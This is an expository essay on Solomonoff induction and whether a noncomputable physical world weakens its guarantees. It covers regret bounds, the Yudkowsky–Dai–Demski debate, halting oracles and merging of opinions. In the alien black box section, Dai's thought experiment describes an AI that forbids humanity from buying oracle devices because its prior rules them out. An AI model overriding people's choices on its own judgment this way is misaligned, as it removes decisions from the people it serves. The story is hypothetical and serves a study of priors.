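# Does it matter for universal induction whether the physical world is computable?

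## The universal inductor and the assumption of a computable world

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and it counts shorter programs as simpler. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and gives the simpler ones more weight. The resulting predictor, the universal inductor, needs no prior knowledge of its subject, and in principle it learns any pattern that a computer could produce. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, even suggest that it solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

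The guarantee behind such claims holds only if some program can calculate the probabilities with which the world produces the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical chapter on the theory, finds the view that nature is computable hard to evaluate. It is not obvious how much a user of the theory would lose if that view were false.

### Predicting one bit at a time

In this theory, bits arrive one after another, and before each bit the predictor states a probability that it will be a 1. A weather record or a series of bird sightings fits this format once coded as zeros and ones, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every problem of induction can take this form.

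The data come from a source, written μ (mu), which is a probability distribution. For each finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the data begin with x. For a fair coin, every string of n bits has probability 2^−n. Given that the data begin with x, the probability that the next bit is b is μ(xb)/μ(x), where xb is x followed by b.

Log loss penalizes a forecast by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A forecast of one half gets a penalty of one bit whatever happens, and a forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of one eighth gets a penalty of three bits. Because the successive probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole string, the penalties add up to minus the logarithm of that probability.

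### What a machine can compute

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, a finite list of rules operating on an unlimited tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A bit sequence is computable if some Turing machine prints it, as one can with the binary digits of π. A probability distribution is computable if some machine, given a string and a margin of error, calculates the string's probability to within that margin and then stops. The distribution for fair coin flips is a simple example.

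Not every program halts. A program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes will halt if there is such a number and otherwise run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it halts, and Turing proved that no machine can do this in every case. If a machine could, somebody could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses the machine to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible. So the halting sequence, the infinite string whose i-th bit records whether the i-th program halts, is well defined, but no Turing machine can print it.

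A number is lower semicomputable if a machine can produce an increasing sequence of values that converges to it, even if there is no way to tell how close the sequence has come. The standard example of such a number that is not computable is Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program made of random coin flips halts. A machine can approximate omega from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's probability to a running total when that program halts.

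The theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a million zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K near a million, because no program much shorter than the record will output it. For a distribution μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Between any two programming languages, these lengths differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other. But Sterkenburg cautions that for any given string, one can make the difference arbitrarily large by choosing a suitable pair of languages.

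### The mixture

The universal inductor, M, gives each string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over every lower semicomputable hypothesis ν (nu). A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than a rival's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

Another definition of the same predictor uses a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine, and gives it coin flips in place of a program. M(x) is then the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, which is why shorter programs get more weight. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives both definitions, which agree up to a constant factor.

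M mixes infinitely many hypotheses, but a mixture of two is enough to show how it learns. Suppose "fair coin" has weight 2^−5 and "always 1" has weight 2^−10. If the data are all ones, each 1 halves the coin's contribution to the sum and leaves the other unchanged. After five ones the two contributions are equal, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of three quarters. After fifteen ones the ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of "always 1", and the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 0.999.

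The definition uses lower semicomputable hypotheses, not just computable distributions, because no machine can list exactly the computable ones. Some programs print a few bits and then never print another, and a machine cannot in general tell these from programs that are merely slow. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, showed that a machine can list all the lower semicomputable hypotheses, including those whose probabilities sum to less than one because the output may stop. With this wider class, M is lower semicomputable, though not computable.

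Hutter points out that widening the class adds no new candidates for the true source. Any proper probability distribution that is lower semicomputable is also computable. If the probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to exactly one, a machine that approaches each probability from below can also bound any one of them from above, by subtracting its lower bounds for the others from one. The two bounds converge, so the machine can calculate the probability to any precision.

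### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved the result on which the reputation of M rests. Suppose that μ is computable. At step t, let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 0, given the bits so far, and let Mₜ be the probability that M gives it. Then

E Σ (Mₜ − μₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + a constant,

where the sum runs over all steps, without end, and E stands for the average over the data sequences that μ might produce. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so with probability one the forecasts of M converge to the true probabilities.

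The proof uses a property called dominance. M is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), so M(x) is at least as large as that term. The total log loss of M therefore exceeds that of the true source μ by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) · ln 2 in natural units. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected extra loss at each step, in natural units, is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities given by M and μ. Summing over all steps and dividing by two gives the bound.

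For a source with a 100-bit program, the bound is about 35, ignoring the constant. Over an infinite run, the expected number of steps at which M misses the true probability by a tenth or more is therefore at most about 3,500. The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source may follow a simple pattern for a million bits and then change, but as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, the program for μ has to describe that change, and K(μ) grows accordingly.

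The probabilities must be computable, but the data need not be. If the source prints the digits of π, the probability that M gives to the correct next digit tends to one. If the source is a fair coin, almost surely no program prints the resulting sequence, because programs are countable and infinite bit sequences are not. But a very short program computes the coin's probabilities, so M converges quickly to forecasts of one half, and no forecaster can expect to do better.

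### Where the assumption enters

The proof uses the computability of μ in the dominance step, where the true source has to be one of the hypotheses in the sum, with a weight above zero. If no program computes μ, then K(μ) is infinite, so the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. Adding the noncomputable hypotheses to the mixture would not help because, as Rathmanner and Hutter observe, their weight of 2^−K is zero, so the sum is unchanged.

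No choice of weights removes the difficulty altogether, because a sum of positive weights can be finite only over a countable collection, and there are uncountably many possible sources. Every Bayesian mixture therefore gives most of them no positive weight. M differs from other mixtures in which sources it includes, namely those a machine can compute. The theorem doesn't cover noncomputable sources, but that doesn't imply that M fails on them. Showing that it fails would take a separate argument, and the answer may differ from one source to another.

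Advocates of the theory have mostly thought that assuming a computable world excludes little. Rathmanner and Hutter reason that scientific models consist of precise rules, which a program can encode. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) grants that noncomputable physics would not be too weird, but judges that the part of the world that matters to humans seems mainly computable. In *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, Szudzik (2012) makes the assumption an explicit hypothesis about nature, the "computable universe hypothesis", which holds that the laws of physics can take the form of a computable model. Sterkenburg quotes a contrary remark by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature is not, so far as Schervish knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

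### Four kinds of noncomputable world

The claim that reality is not computable can mean several things, which bear on M in different ways.

- **Noncomputable solutions.** The laws may lead from computable beginnings to noncomputable states, as Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved for the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, and *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a case in which the height of the wave at the origin at time 2π is a number that no machine can compute.
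- **Noncomputable constants.** A law of quite ordinary form may contain a number whose digits no program prints, as with a coin whose bias is such a number.
- **Irreducible chance.** Events such as radioactive decay may have no determining cause, so that no program predicts the outcomes, but as long as a program can calculate their probabilities Solomonoff's theorem already applies.
- **A usable oracle.** There may be a hypercomputer, a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can, for instance a halting oracle, which correctly reports for any program whether it ever stops; *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of the search for such devices, traces the theoretical idea to a paper of Turing's from 1939.

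Noncomputable solutions to a physical equation do not necessarily provide a usable oracle. *Hypercomputation*, a study of machines more powerful than Turing's, distinguishes whether the universe contains noncomputable processes from whether anybody can access them. Kieu's *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* describes how one might compute with the wave equation by preparing the starting wave precisely, letting it run, and reading off the noncomputable value. The scheme works only if real waves obey the equation exactly and the reading is infinitely precise. M receives only bits, so a noncomputable quantity in physics takes the data outside the theorem only if it makes the probabilities of those bits noncomputable.

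### Reliability and optimality

How well M does in a noncomputable world depends on the standard used to judge it, and Sterkenburg's chapter distinguishes two. One is reliability, or convergence to the truth. M is reliable in such a world if its forecasts still approach the true probabilities even though no program computes them. Solomonoff's theorem is a result about reliability, and it assumes that the world is computable.

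Optimality means doing about as well as any rival predictor, whatever the truth may be. It is measured by regret, the total loss of one predictor minus that of another on the same data. Optimality matters because the prediction methods people develop are plausibly computable, even if nature is not. The natural rivals are therefore the computable forecasters, algorithms that take the bits seen so far and output a probability for the next one. Against each of these, the regret of M stays below a fixed bound on every sequence, computable or not.

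M can meet one standard and fail the other in the same world. If a source is too hard for any forecaster to predict, M may do no worse than any of them even though it never converges to the truth. Whether that should count as success depends on whether the comparison includes only forecasters who run an algorithm or also someone who has come across a halting oracle and learned to trust it.

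## The case that a noncomputable world does no harm

People who think that noncomputable physics would not matter to universal induction judge M by optimality. They argue that even if the world turns out to be noncomputable, a user of M could not have done much better with any other algorithm.

### Yudkowsky's answer

A short statement of the position appeared in 2009 on a mailing list about logic. Abram Demski had objected that Solomonoff's distribution assumes a computable universe. He thought a noncomputable universe was at least conceivable, however unlikely, so a truly universal distribution should allow for it. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, agreed, having looked for a broader distribution and found an argument that none could cover everything.

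Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied in Dai's thread the same day that the theory does not assume the world is computable. Its purpose, he wrote, is to beat "any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe". If a computer could carry out someone's reasoning about a system they believe to be noncomputable, that reasoning is already in the mixture.

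The next day, Dai conceded that a computable human could not beat the distribution in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in noncomputable physics would not seem to give such a person any advantage. Dai's remaining doubt was about people who might build a noncomputable device into their own thinking.

Demski pointed out that Yudkowsky's description does not single out M, since other noncomputable distributions dominate M. But Demski later took Yudkowsky's reply to limit what a better distribution could achieve. Anyone using one would have to approximate it on a computer. The approximation would be computable, so it could not strictly dominate M.

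### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

The formula for M sums over probability distributions, and Yudkowsky's answer depends on interpreting each one as a forecasting method that somebody might adopt. Another natural interpretation is that each distribution is a possible world, a program that might be generating the data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts this way, from the assumption that our world is computed. Under that interpretation, M looks like a bet that one of the programs is real.

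Both interpretations fit the same formula because every forecaster corresponds to a distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that the first bit is a 1 and, after seeing a 1, a probability of 0.8 that the next is also a 1. Multiplying the two gives the string 11 a probability of 0.4. Doing the same for every other string produces a complete probability distribution. If an algorithm makes the forecasts, an algorithm can also do the multiplying, so the distribution is computable and has a positive weight in M. This is true even if the forecasts are wrong and the data don't come from a program.

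As Sterkenburg shows, a mixture's forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts in the pool. A forecaster's weight changes only according to the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred, so its designer's beliefs about the world don't affect the calculation.

The pool contains programs that simulate physical laws, programs that extrapolate from past averages, and programs that combine the two. It also contains the methods of people who believe in oracles. Suppose someone is convinced that a device, whose answers appear in the data, solves the halting problem. They can't compute the device's next answer, but they can use its past answers to forecast something else, such as whether mathematicians will find a counterexample to a conjecture. A program can draw the same conclusions from the same data, so M includes this method too, and will come to rely on it if its forecasts are good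 enough. None of the programs has to represent the device as an oracle. In an earlier post, *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai imagined an inductor that refuses to believe in such an alien black box; on Yudkowsky's view, this refusal need not make its forecasts any worse.

This interpretation also changes what a user of the theory has to assume. Sterkenburg distinguishes the original Church-Turing thesis, which concerns the procedures people can follow, from a physical version, according to which nature itself is computable. Someone who regards the hypotheses as an exhaustive list of possible worlds needs the physical version, but someone who regards them as an exhaustive list of forecasting methods needs only the original, which is much less controversial. Schervish's remark that nature need not share the statistician's limits is then no longer an objection, because M is being compared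 with the statisticians.

### The bound on regret

Yudkowsky's claim rests on the first half of the proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem. That half compares the total losses of M and the true source μ. The proof uses the fact that μ is the true source only in the averaging that follows, so the comparison holds for any forecaster. Let ν be the forecaster's distribution, w its weight in M, and x any string of bits.

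1. M(x) ≥ w · ν(x), because w · ν(x) is one of the non-negative terms that add up to M(x).
2. −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w), by taking logarithms and changing the signs.
3. Since −log₂ M(x) and −log₂ ν(x) are the total losses of M and of the forecaster, the regret of M on x is at most log₂(1/w).

The string x can be anything, so the bound holds after every bit of every infinite sequence, whether the bits come from a program, a coin, an oracle or a malicious opponent. With the weights 2^−K(ν), the bound is K(ν), so a rival's lead over M, in bits, never exceeds the length of the shortest program for the rival's distribution. Yudkowsky gave the same argument in Dai's thread that June, calling the proof relatively trivial and stressing that it works whether or not the environment is computable. Sterkenburg connects the result with the broader field of prediction with expert advice, which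 studies how to combine experts' forecasts so as to do nearly as well as the best expert.

If a forecaster has a weight of 2^−100, its lead over M never exceeds 100 bits. That averages at most 0.1 bits per round over a thousand rounds, and 0.0001 bits per round over a million. M might lose the 100 bits gradually, by assigning probability one half to the actual outcome in a hundred rounds where the forecaster assigns it probability 1. M might also lose them all in one round, by assigning probability 2^−100 to an outcome to which the forecaster assigns probability 1. Once the forecaster is 100 bits ahead, it cannot gain any more until M has recovered some of the loss.

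### What the bound rules out

Suppose that a noncomputable process produces the data and that a forecaster with weight 2^−100 in M averages a loss of 0.9 bits per round. Always forecasting one half would give a loss of 1 bit per round, so the forecaster has found some regularity, even if it cannot predict most of the process. After a thousand rounds it is 100 bits ahead of the constant forecast, and the bound does not yet guarantee that M is ahead at all. After a million rounds the forecaster is 100,000 bits ahead and M is at least 99,900 bits ahead. In the long run M's average loss is no higher than the forecaster's, whether the forecaster averages 0.999 bits, 0.9 or 0.01.

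It follows that when the task is to predict the next bit and the score is log loss, M can exploit any regularity that a computable agent can learn. A regularity is learnable in this sense if a single algorithm can use it to reduce total loss below some baseline by an amount that grows without limit. M's total loss then falls below the same baseline by an amount that also grows without limit. This is the defenders' strongest point. A critic who says that M would miss some noncomputable pattern has to explain how people could use the pattern to predict bits without following an algorithm, since M contains any algorithm they might follow.

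The result is about "a single algorithm" that goes on working as the sequence grows. For any sequence, a program with the first thousand bits written into it forecasts those bits perfectly. But the shortest such program will normally be about a thousand bits long, so the bound allows it a lead of about a thousand bits over M, and M would lose no more than that by assigning probability one half to every bit. The result also doesn't guarantee that M will capture small gains. If a pattern saves a forecaster 50 bits in total and the forecaster's program is 100 bits long, M may never take advantage of the pattern.

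The constant may be very large for sophisticated forecasters. If the shortest program that reproduces an expert's forecasts is a megabyte long, the expert could lead M by as much as eight million bits. On a record of one million bits, a bound that large would guarantee nothing useful. A defender can reply that a much shorter program might forecast nearly as well as the expert, and that M has to keep up with that program too. This may often be true, but the theorem does not guarantee it, so for any particular expert it is a guess.

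### Success wherever success is possible

Sterkenburg compares the move from reliability to optimality with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's "vindication" of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, since nobody can rule out a sequence of events on which it fails. He tried to show instead that induction succeeds if any method does. By induction he meant the "straight rule", which estimates an event's long-run frequency as its frequency so far. If the proportion of 1s in a sequence approaches a limit, the rule's estimates approach it too, and if there is no limit, no method can find one.

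Reichenbach's version did not convince people, but Sterkenburg thinks that the version based on computable forecasters may be more promising. It covers any pattern that an algorithm can exploit, which is far more than limiting frequencies, and it quantifies the loss at every finite stage. There may be noncomputable data on which M does badly, but every computable forecaster also does badly on such data, to within a constant. The user can know this without settling whether nature is computable.

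Sterkenburg mentions a second argument for the same conclusion but doesn't rely on it. Suppose that a person's forecasts come from a computable distribution ν. According to the person's own probabilities, the data follow ν, so Solomonoff's theorem applies with ν in place of the true source. The person must therefore be certain that M's forecasts will converge to their own. This holds even if the person suspects that the world contains oracles, provided that their forecasts are still computable. But the certainty depends on ν, which may be wrong, and in that case M's forecasts might never converge to ν's. Sterkenburg adds that the argument is harder to interpret when the pool includes, as M's does, hypotheses whose output may stop.

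M is not computable, unlike the algorithms the defenders compare it with. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument implies that no computable forecaster can keep up with all the others, as M does.

### Doing badly in absolute terms

The bound only compares M's loss with that of other forecasters, so M can satisfy it and still forecast very poorly. If an opponent can work out M's forecasts and always produces whichever bit M gives the lower probability, M never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, and so loses at least one bit in every round. Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in Dai's thread, in which an environment places ladies and tigers behind doors so that some decision procedure always chooses wrongly. He expected M's probabilities to approach one half, so that its total loss would stay within a fixed distance of the loss of a forecaster who treated each door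 as a coin flip.

The bound shows that M's forecasts converge to one half. A forecaster that always assigns probability one half loses exactly one bit per round. Suppose its weight in M is 2^−10, so that M's total loss can never exceed the forecaster's by more than 10 bits. In each round where M gives the actual bit a probability below 0.4, M loses at least 0.32 bits more than the forecaster. M never makes up this difference, because it loses at least one bit in every round. There can therefore be at most 31 such rounds. The same reasoning gives a finite limit for any other probability below one half.

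No computable forecaster does much better than M on this sequence. M loses at least n bits in n rounds, so any computable rival must lose at least n bits minus the length of its own program. The sequence is as unpredictable as coin flips to an algorithm, so a defender can fairly say that an algorithm should forecast one half. Yet the sequence follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and anybody with a powerful enough oracle could predict every bit. The defence works only if nobody has such an oracle, or at least if the comparison excludes anyone who does. It also depends on the scoring. *does solomonoff always win* describes a game with a different payoff, in which a player who always makes the same guess can do acceptably on a sequence like this while the universal inductor does badly.

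### Low regret without convergence

Sterkenburg points out that a mixture is not guaranteed a stronger kind of optimality, which is convergence to the truth on every sequence where some forecaster in its pool converges. If a forecaster's total loss on a sequence is finite, the mixture's total loss is also finite, so its loss per round must shrink to zero. But a forecaster's losses can shrink to zero and still add up to infinity, and then the bound no longer forces the mixture to converge.

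A pool of two forecasters is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the data are all 1s. From round 2 on, the cautious forecaster assigns the outcome 1 a probability of 1 − 1/t in round t, which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product of these probabilities up to round n is 1/n, so its total loss is log₂ n bits. The erratic forecaster assigns the outcome 1 a probability of 1 in every round except the powers of four (4, 16, 64 and so on), when it assigns 1/2. It loses one bit in each of those rounds, so its total loss is about half the cautious forecaster's.

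By round 1,048,576, which is the tenth power of four, the cautious forecaster has lost 20 bits and the erratic one 10. An equal mixture of the two therefore gives the erratic forecaster 1,024 times as much weight as the cautious one. At the next power of four, the erratic forecaster gives a 1 a probability of one half, so the mixture gives it a probability only slightly above one half. The mixture's probability gets closer to one half at each later power of four, so the mixture doesn't converge to the truth, although the cautious forecaster does. Even so, the mixture's total loss is well below the cautious forecaster's, because the cautious forecaster's small losses in every round add up to more than the erratic one's larger but rare losses.

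M does converge in this example, since a sequence of 1s is computable. More generally, suppose that some computable forecaster's probability for the actual bit tends to one. From some round onwards, that probability stays above 0.9. A program that stores the bits up to that round and then prints whichever bit the forecaster favours would output the whole sequence. The sequence is therefore computable, and M converges on it by Solomonoff's theorem. So on a noncomputable sequence, no computable forecaster ever becomes confident and stays right. The most any algorithm can achieve there is a low average loss, and M will match it.

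On noncomputable data, though, even two versions of M can disagree forever about what comes next. Different programming languages give different versions, and each version is one of the hypotheses in the other's mixture, so their total losses never differ by more than a fixed number of bits on any sequence. Yet Sterkenburg cites a proof that for every pair of versions there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge to each other. These sequences must be noncomputable, because both versions converge to the truth on computable ones.

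## The case that the inductor would be blind

Dai argued against M in *is induction unformalizable?*, four years before the exchange with Yudkowsky. Dai's objection was that a user of M could never believe certain claims about the world, however much evidence came in, although ordinary people would eventually believe them.

### The alien black box

*is induction unformalizable?* tells a story in which aliens inform humanity that some physical laws are not computable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, each able to answer one query per hour, and give away one sample, which nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so many people want to buy a box. The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior, which on Dai's account gives zero probability to a halting oracle, so it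 attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

The argument has three premises: a noncomputable world is conceivable, enough evidence could persuade people that they live in one, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The third is a fact about Bayesian updating. Jan Leike writes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that a hypothesis with a prior of zero is refuted from the beginning. If all three premises hold, M does not fully capture what people mean by induction.

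To defend the first two premises, Demski observed in *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007) that physicists and mathematicians constantly use models they can define but not compute, and he concluded that an AI should be able to use them too. In *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009), he added that this doesn't require people to think in ways that computers cannot. A computer can also use a model with "holes", meaningful questions that no computation will definitively answer.

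### What has probability zero

M gives a positive probability to every finite record of the box's answers, but zero probability to the claim that the box is right about every program. Suppose the scientists ask about program 1, program 2 and so on, and write down each answer as a bit. If the box works, the record is the halting sequence. The claim that the box is right about every program concerns the whole infinite sequence, so its probability is the limit of the probabilities that M gives to longer and longer correct records.

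That limit is zero. Suppose instead that the probabilities levelled off at 1%. At some point the correct record would have a probability below 1.5%. From then on, at most one continuation of any given length could have a probability above 0.75%, because two would add up to more than 1.5%. A machine could approximate M from below, wait for a continuation to pass 0.75%, and print it. It would print the whole halting sequence, which no machine can do.

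So Dai is right that a user of M can never give any credence to the claim that the box always answers correctly. But they need not attribute its successes to chance, because M includes methods that use the box's answers to forecast other events. A commenter on Dai's later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, described one that predicts what happens when people run the programs. It gives a program no chance of halting at any step if the box says the program will run forever, and a small chance at every step otherwise. The method blends these forecasts with a fallback in case the box is wrong. A user of M could therefore learn to rely on the box without giving any credence to the claim that it never errs.

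The proof that the limit is zero works for any computable distribution, not only for M. If all of a person's opinions about the record come from one computable distribution, that person also gives the infinite claim a probability of zero. People who would give the aliens a small chance of telling the truth must therefore hold some belief that doesn't come from such a distribution. They may well hold one, since people have opinions about whole theories as well as about data. But this requirement makes the second premise more demanding than it looks in the story, where the people seem to reason in an ordinary way and only the AI has a peculiar restriction.

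### Why a stronger prior does not help

Giving the machines in the mixture a halting oracle fixes this case but not the general problem. Their programs can then print the halting sequence, so the new mixture gives the aliens' claim a positive probability. But by Turing's argument, the new machines cannot solve their own halting problem, so the new mixture gives zero probability to a box that does. The same argument applies to machines with a stronger oracle.

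Dai had previously proposed skipping all the levels by measuring simplicity in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define nearly everything they study. Each description of an object in that language would add n^−l to the object's probability, where l is the description's length and n is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Halting oracles have short descriptions in that language, as do the oracles above them.

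By 2005 Dai had found that this prior has the same defect. The aliens might claim to have a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". The device therefore has no finite description in the language of set theory, so the prior gives it zero probability. Dai thought such a device very unlikely but not completely impossible.

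One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* doubted that the device is conceivable, because someone could ask it whether the universe entails that it will answer "no" to that same question. Dai replied that the device only judges sentences in a particular logic. Describing a universe that contains the device would take a richer language, so the device would be deciding truths about something simpler than the universe. This answers the objection, but it also means that for every proposed language there could be another device that the language can't describe.

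Another commenter suggested that if such a device turned up, people should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. They could then start again with a stronger prior. But a Bayesian is supposed to update a prior in response to evidence, not replace it, so the need for a replacement would support Dai's claim that the original prior was not universal. Dai wanted either a method that assigns some probability to every such device or a principled reason for assigning zero to some of them, and had found neither.

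### An argument from Berry's paradox

Dai's second argument, which doesn't involve aliens, is related to Berry's paradox. The paradox comes from the phrase "the smallest possible integer not definable by a given number of words". If the given number is large enough, the phrase itself defines the integer in fewer words.

The argument requires an extremely small threshold. Dai used 1/3^^^3, written in Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes.

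1. Take any probability distribution P over an infinite list of objects, such as the integers.
2. Only finitely many objects can have a probability of at least 1/3^^^3, since the total is one. So there is a first object on the list, x, with a probability below 1/3^^^3.
3. The phrase "the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3" is a short description of x.
4. A universal distribution should give a reasonable probability to anything with a short description.
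5. P gives x almost none, so P is not universal.

Several readers objected to the third step because the description of x has to include a description of P, which may be long, but this makes little difference. Even if the full description took a million bits, halving the probability for each bit would still leave 2^−1,000,000, which is far larger than 1/3^^^3. If P has a still longer description, one can choose a smaller threshold. The objection would succeed only if P had no finite description, but M has a finite description.

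A more serious objection is that the phrase defines x without telling a machine how to find it. When P is M, no short program can print x, because if one could, M would give x a much higher probability. M measures simplicity by program length, so x is extremely complex by that measure. Dai accepted this but thought a correct formalization of induction should still count the phrase as a short description of x, because noncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to people. A reader who sees no reason to expect such a device could equally conclude that x deserves its tiny probability.

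In the 2009 thread, Demski questioned the fourth step. He doubted that description length alone should determine probability, though he didn't regard this as the best objection. He asked whether Dai could derive the paradox just from the requirement that a universal prior dominate other priors.

Dai answered with a second distribution, P′. For each n, P′ assigns probability 1/3^n to the first object whose probability under P is below 1/3^^^n, and it distributes the rest in proportion to P. When n is 2, for example, P′ assigns one ninth to an object whose probability under P is less than one in 7.6 trillion. The ratio of P′ to P on these objects grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. This version doesn't depend on any view about simplicity, so Demski's doubt no longer applies. It proves that every definable prior fails to dominate some other definable prior.

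However, the result doesn't give anyone a way to outpredict M, because no algorithm can produce P′'s forecasts when P is M. Dai acknowledged that Yudkowsky's defence of M seemed to make the situation acceptable. Demski also allowed that a good theory might remain open to the paradox and explain why that does no harm.

### Will there ever be another zero?

In Dai's third argument, the data are a sequence built from the Busy Beaver numbers. The n-th Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the longest finite running time of any n-state Turing machine. The sequence starts with BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. The first five blocks contain 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 ones. The sequence has infinitely many zeros, and no program can print it because the Busy Beaver numbers outgrow every computable function.

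Dai claimed that the probability M assigns to another zero ever appearing gets arbitrarily close to 0 as the data continue. A mathematician who recognizes that the sequence may not be computable would instead keep that probability above some fixed level.

The claim about M follows from the way the weights change within a block. Some hypotheses predict ones forever, and others predict another zero later. Each further 1 lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted a zero there, but not the weight of "ones forever". Suppose that "ones forever" has a weight of one thousandth at the start of a block. By the time the total weight of the hypotheses that predict a later zero has fallen to one hundred-thousandth, the probability of another zero is about one in a hundred. If the ones never stopped, this probability would fall to 0.

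Each block ends, so the claim also requires the blocks to be long enough for the probability to fall. In the 2009 thread, Dai used BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, and this spacing makes the claim easier to establish. Once the numbers are large, doubling the number of states leaves room for a machine that computes the previous Busy Beaver number and then applies any given computable function to it. Later blocks will therefore exceed any waiting time that a program calculates from the blocks so far.

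Yudkowsky replied that the comparison should be about the next bit. If the mathematician is repeatedly asked for the probability that the next bit is a zero, the answers also approach 0. The mathematician is computable, so the mixture already includes those answers. Yudkowsky couldn't see why M would give a very low probability to ever seeing another zero. He also suspected the mathematician of inconsistency, for being sure that a zero will come while doubting that any particular number of ones is high enough. He said that if the mathematician may answer the question about "ever" separately, M should be asked it separately too.

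Whether the mathematician is inconsistent depends on which numbers they have in mind. If another zero is certain to come, there must be some number of bits within which it has, say, a 99% chance of coming. So nobody can consistently be certain of another zero and also think, for every number of bits, that it will probably take longer. But the mathematician can think this about every number they can calculate, while being certain that the zero will come after BB(n) ones, a number they can define but not calculate.

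Dai later defended beliefs of this kind more generally. A person might assign a probability of 1/BB(100) to the next symbol being a zero, without being able to calculate that probability. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant allowing inconsistent distributions. Demski preferred to call them incompletely specified, since the person can prove some facts about the probabilities but not others.

### Small regret and opposite beliefs

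Two simple forecasters show that Dai and Yudkowsky can both be right. After a zero, the patient forecaster gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is also zero. If it is a one instead, the probability of a zero drops to 1/3 for the next bit, then 1/4 after another one, and so on. Its probability of seeing n ones in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1), or 1/(n + 1). This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the patient forecaster is always certain that another zero will come eventually. The other forecaster is certain that there will be only ones.

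If a mixture gives the two forecasters equal weight at the start of a block, then after a million ones the patient forecaster's weight is about a millionth of the other's.

| After a million ones | Patient forecaster | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next bit is a zero | about one in a million | about one in a trillion |
| Probability that a zero ever comes | 1 | about one in a million |

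Both give the next 1 a probability of almost one, but their probabilities that another zero will ever appear are almost as far apart as possible. The mixture's regret is still small. It loses about 19 bits fewer than the patient forecaster over the million ones. If a zero then appears, the mixture loses about 20 bits more, which leaves it one bit behind. The patient forecaster has a weight of one half in the mixture, so it can never be more than one bit ahead, whatever the data.

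The patient forecaster is computable, so it is one of the hypotheses in M. M can therefore keep its total loss close to that of a computable forecaster and still disagree with it about the unbounded future. Yudkowsky's bound is correct, but it doesn't imply that M will share the long-run beliefs of every forecaster whose next-bit predictions it matches. The question about zeros is a better example for Dai than the black box because the contrary belief about zeros does come from a computable distribution.

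### What merging requires

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under a certain condition, two sets of long-run beliefs must converge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on their theorem, measures the distance between two distributions after n observations as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event, including events that involve the whole infinite future. Let Q be the true source and P the predictor. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, the distance shrinks to zero on almost every sequence that Q produces.

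This condition is called absolute continuity. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) describes it as the classical sense in which two distributions start out sufficiently close. The predictor may give the truth a very low probability at first, but it must not rule out anything that could happen.

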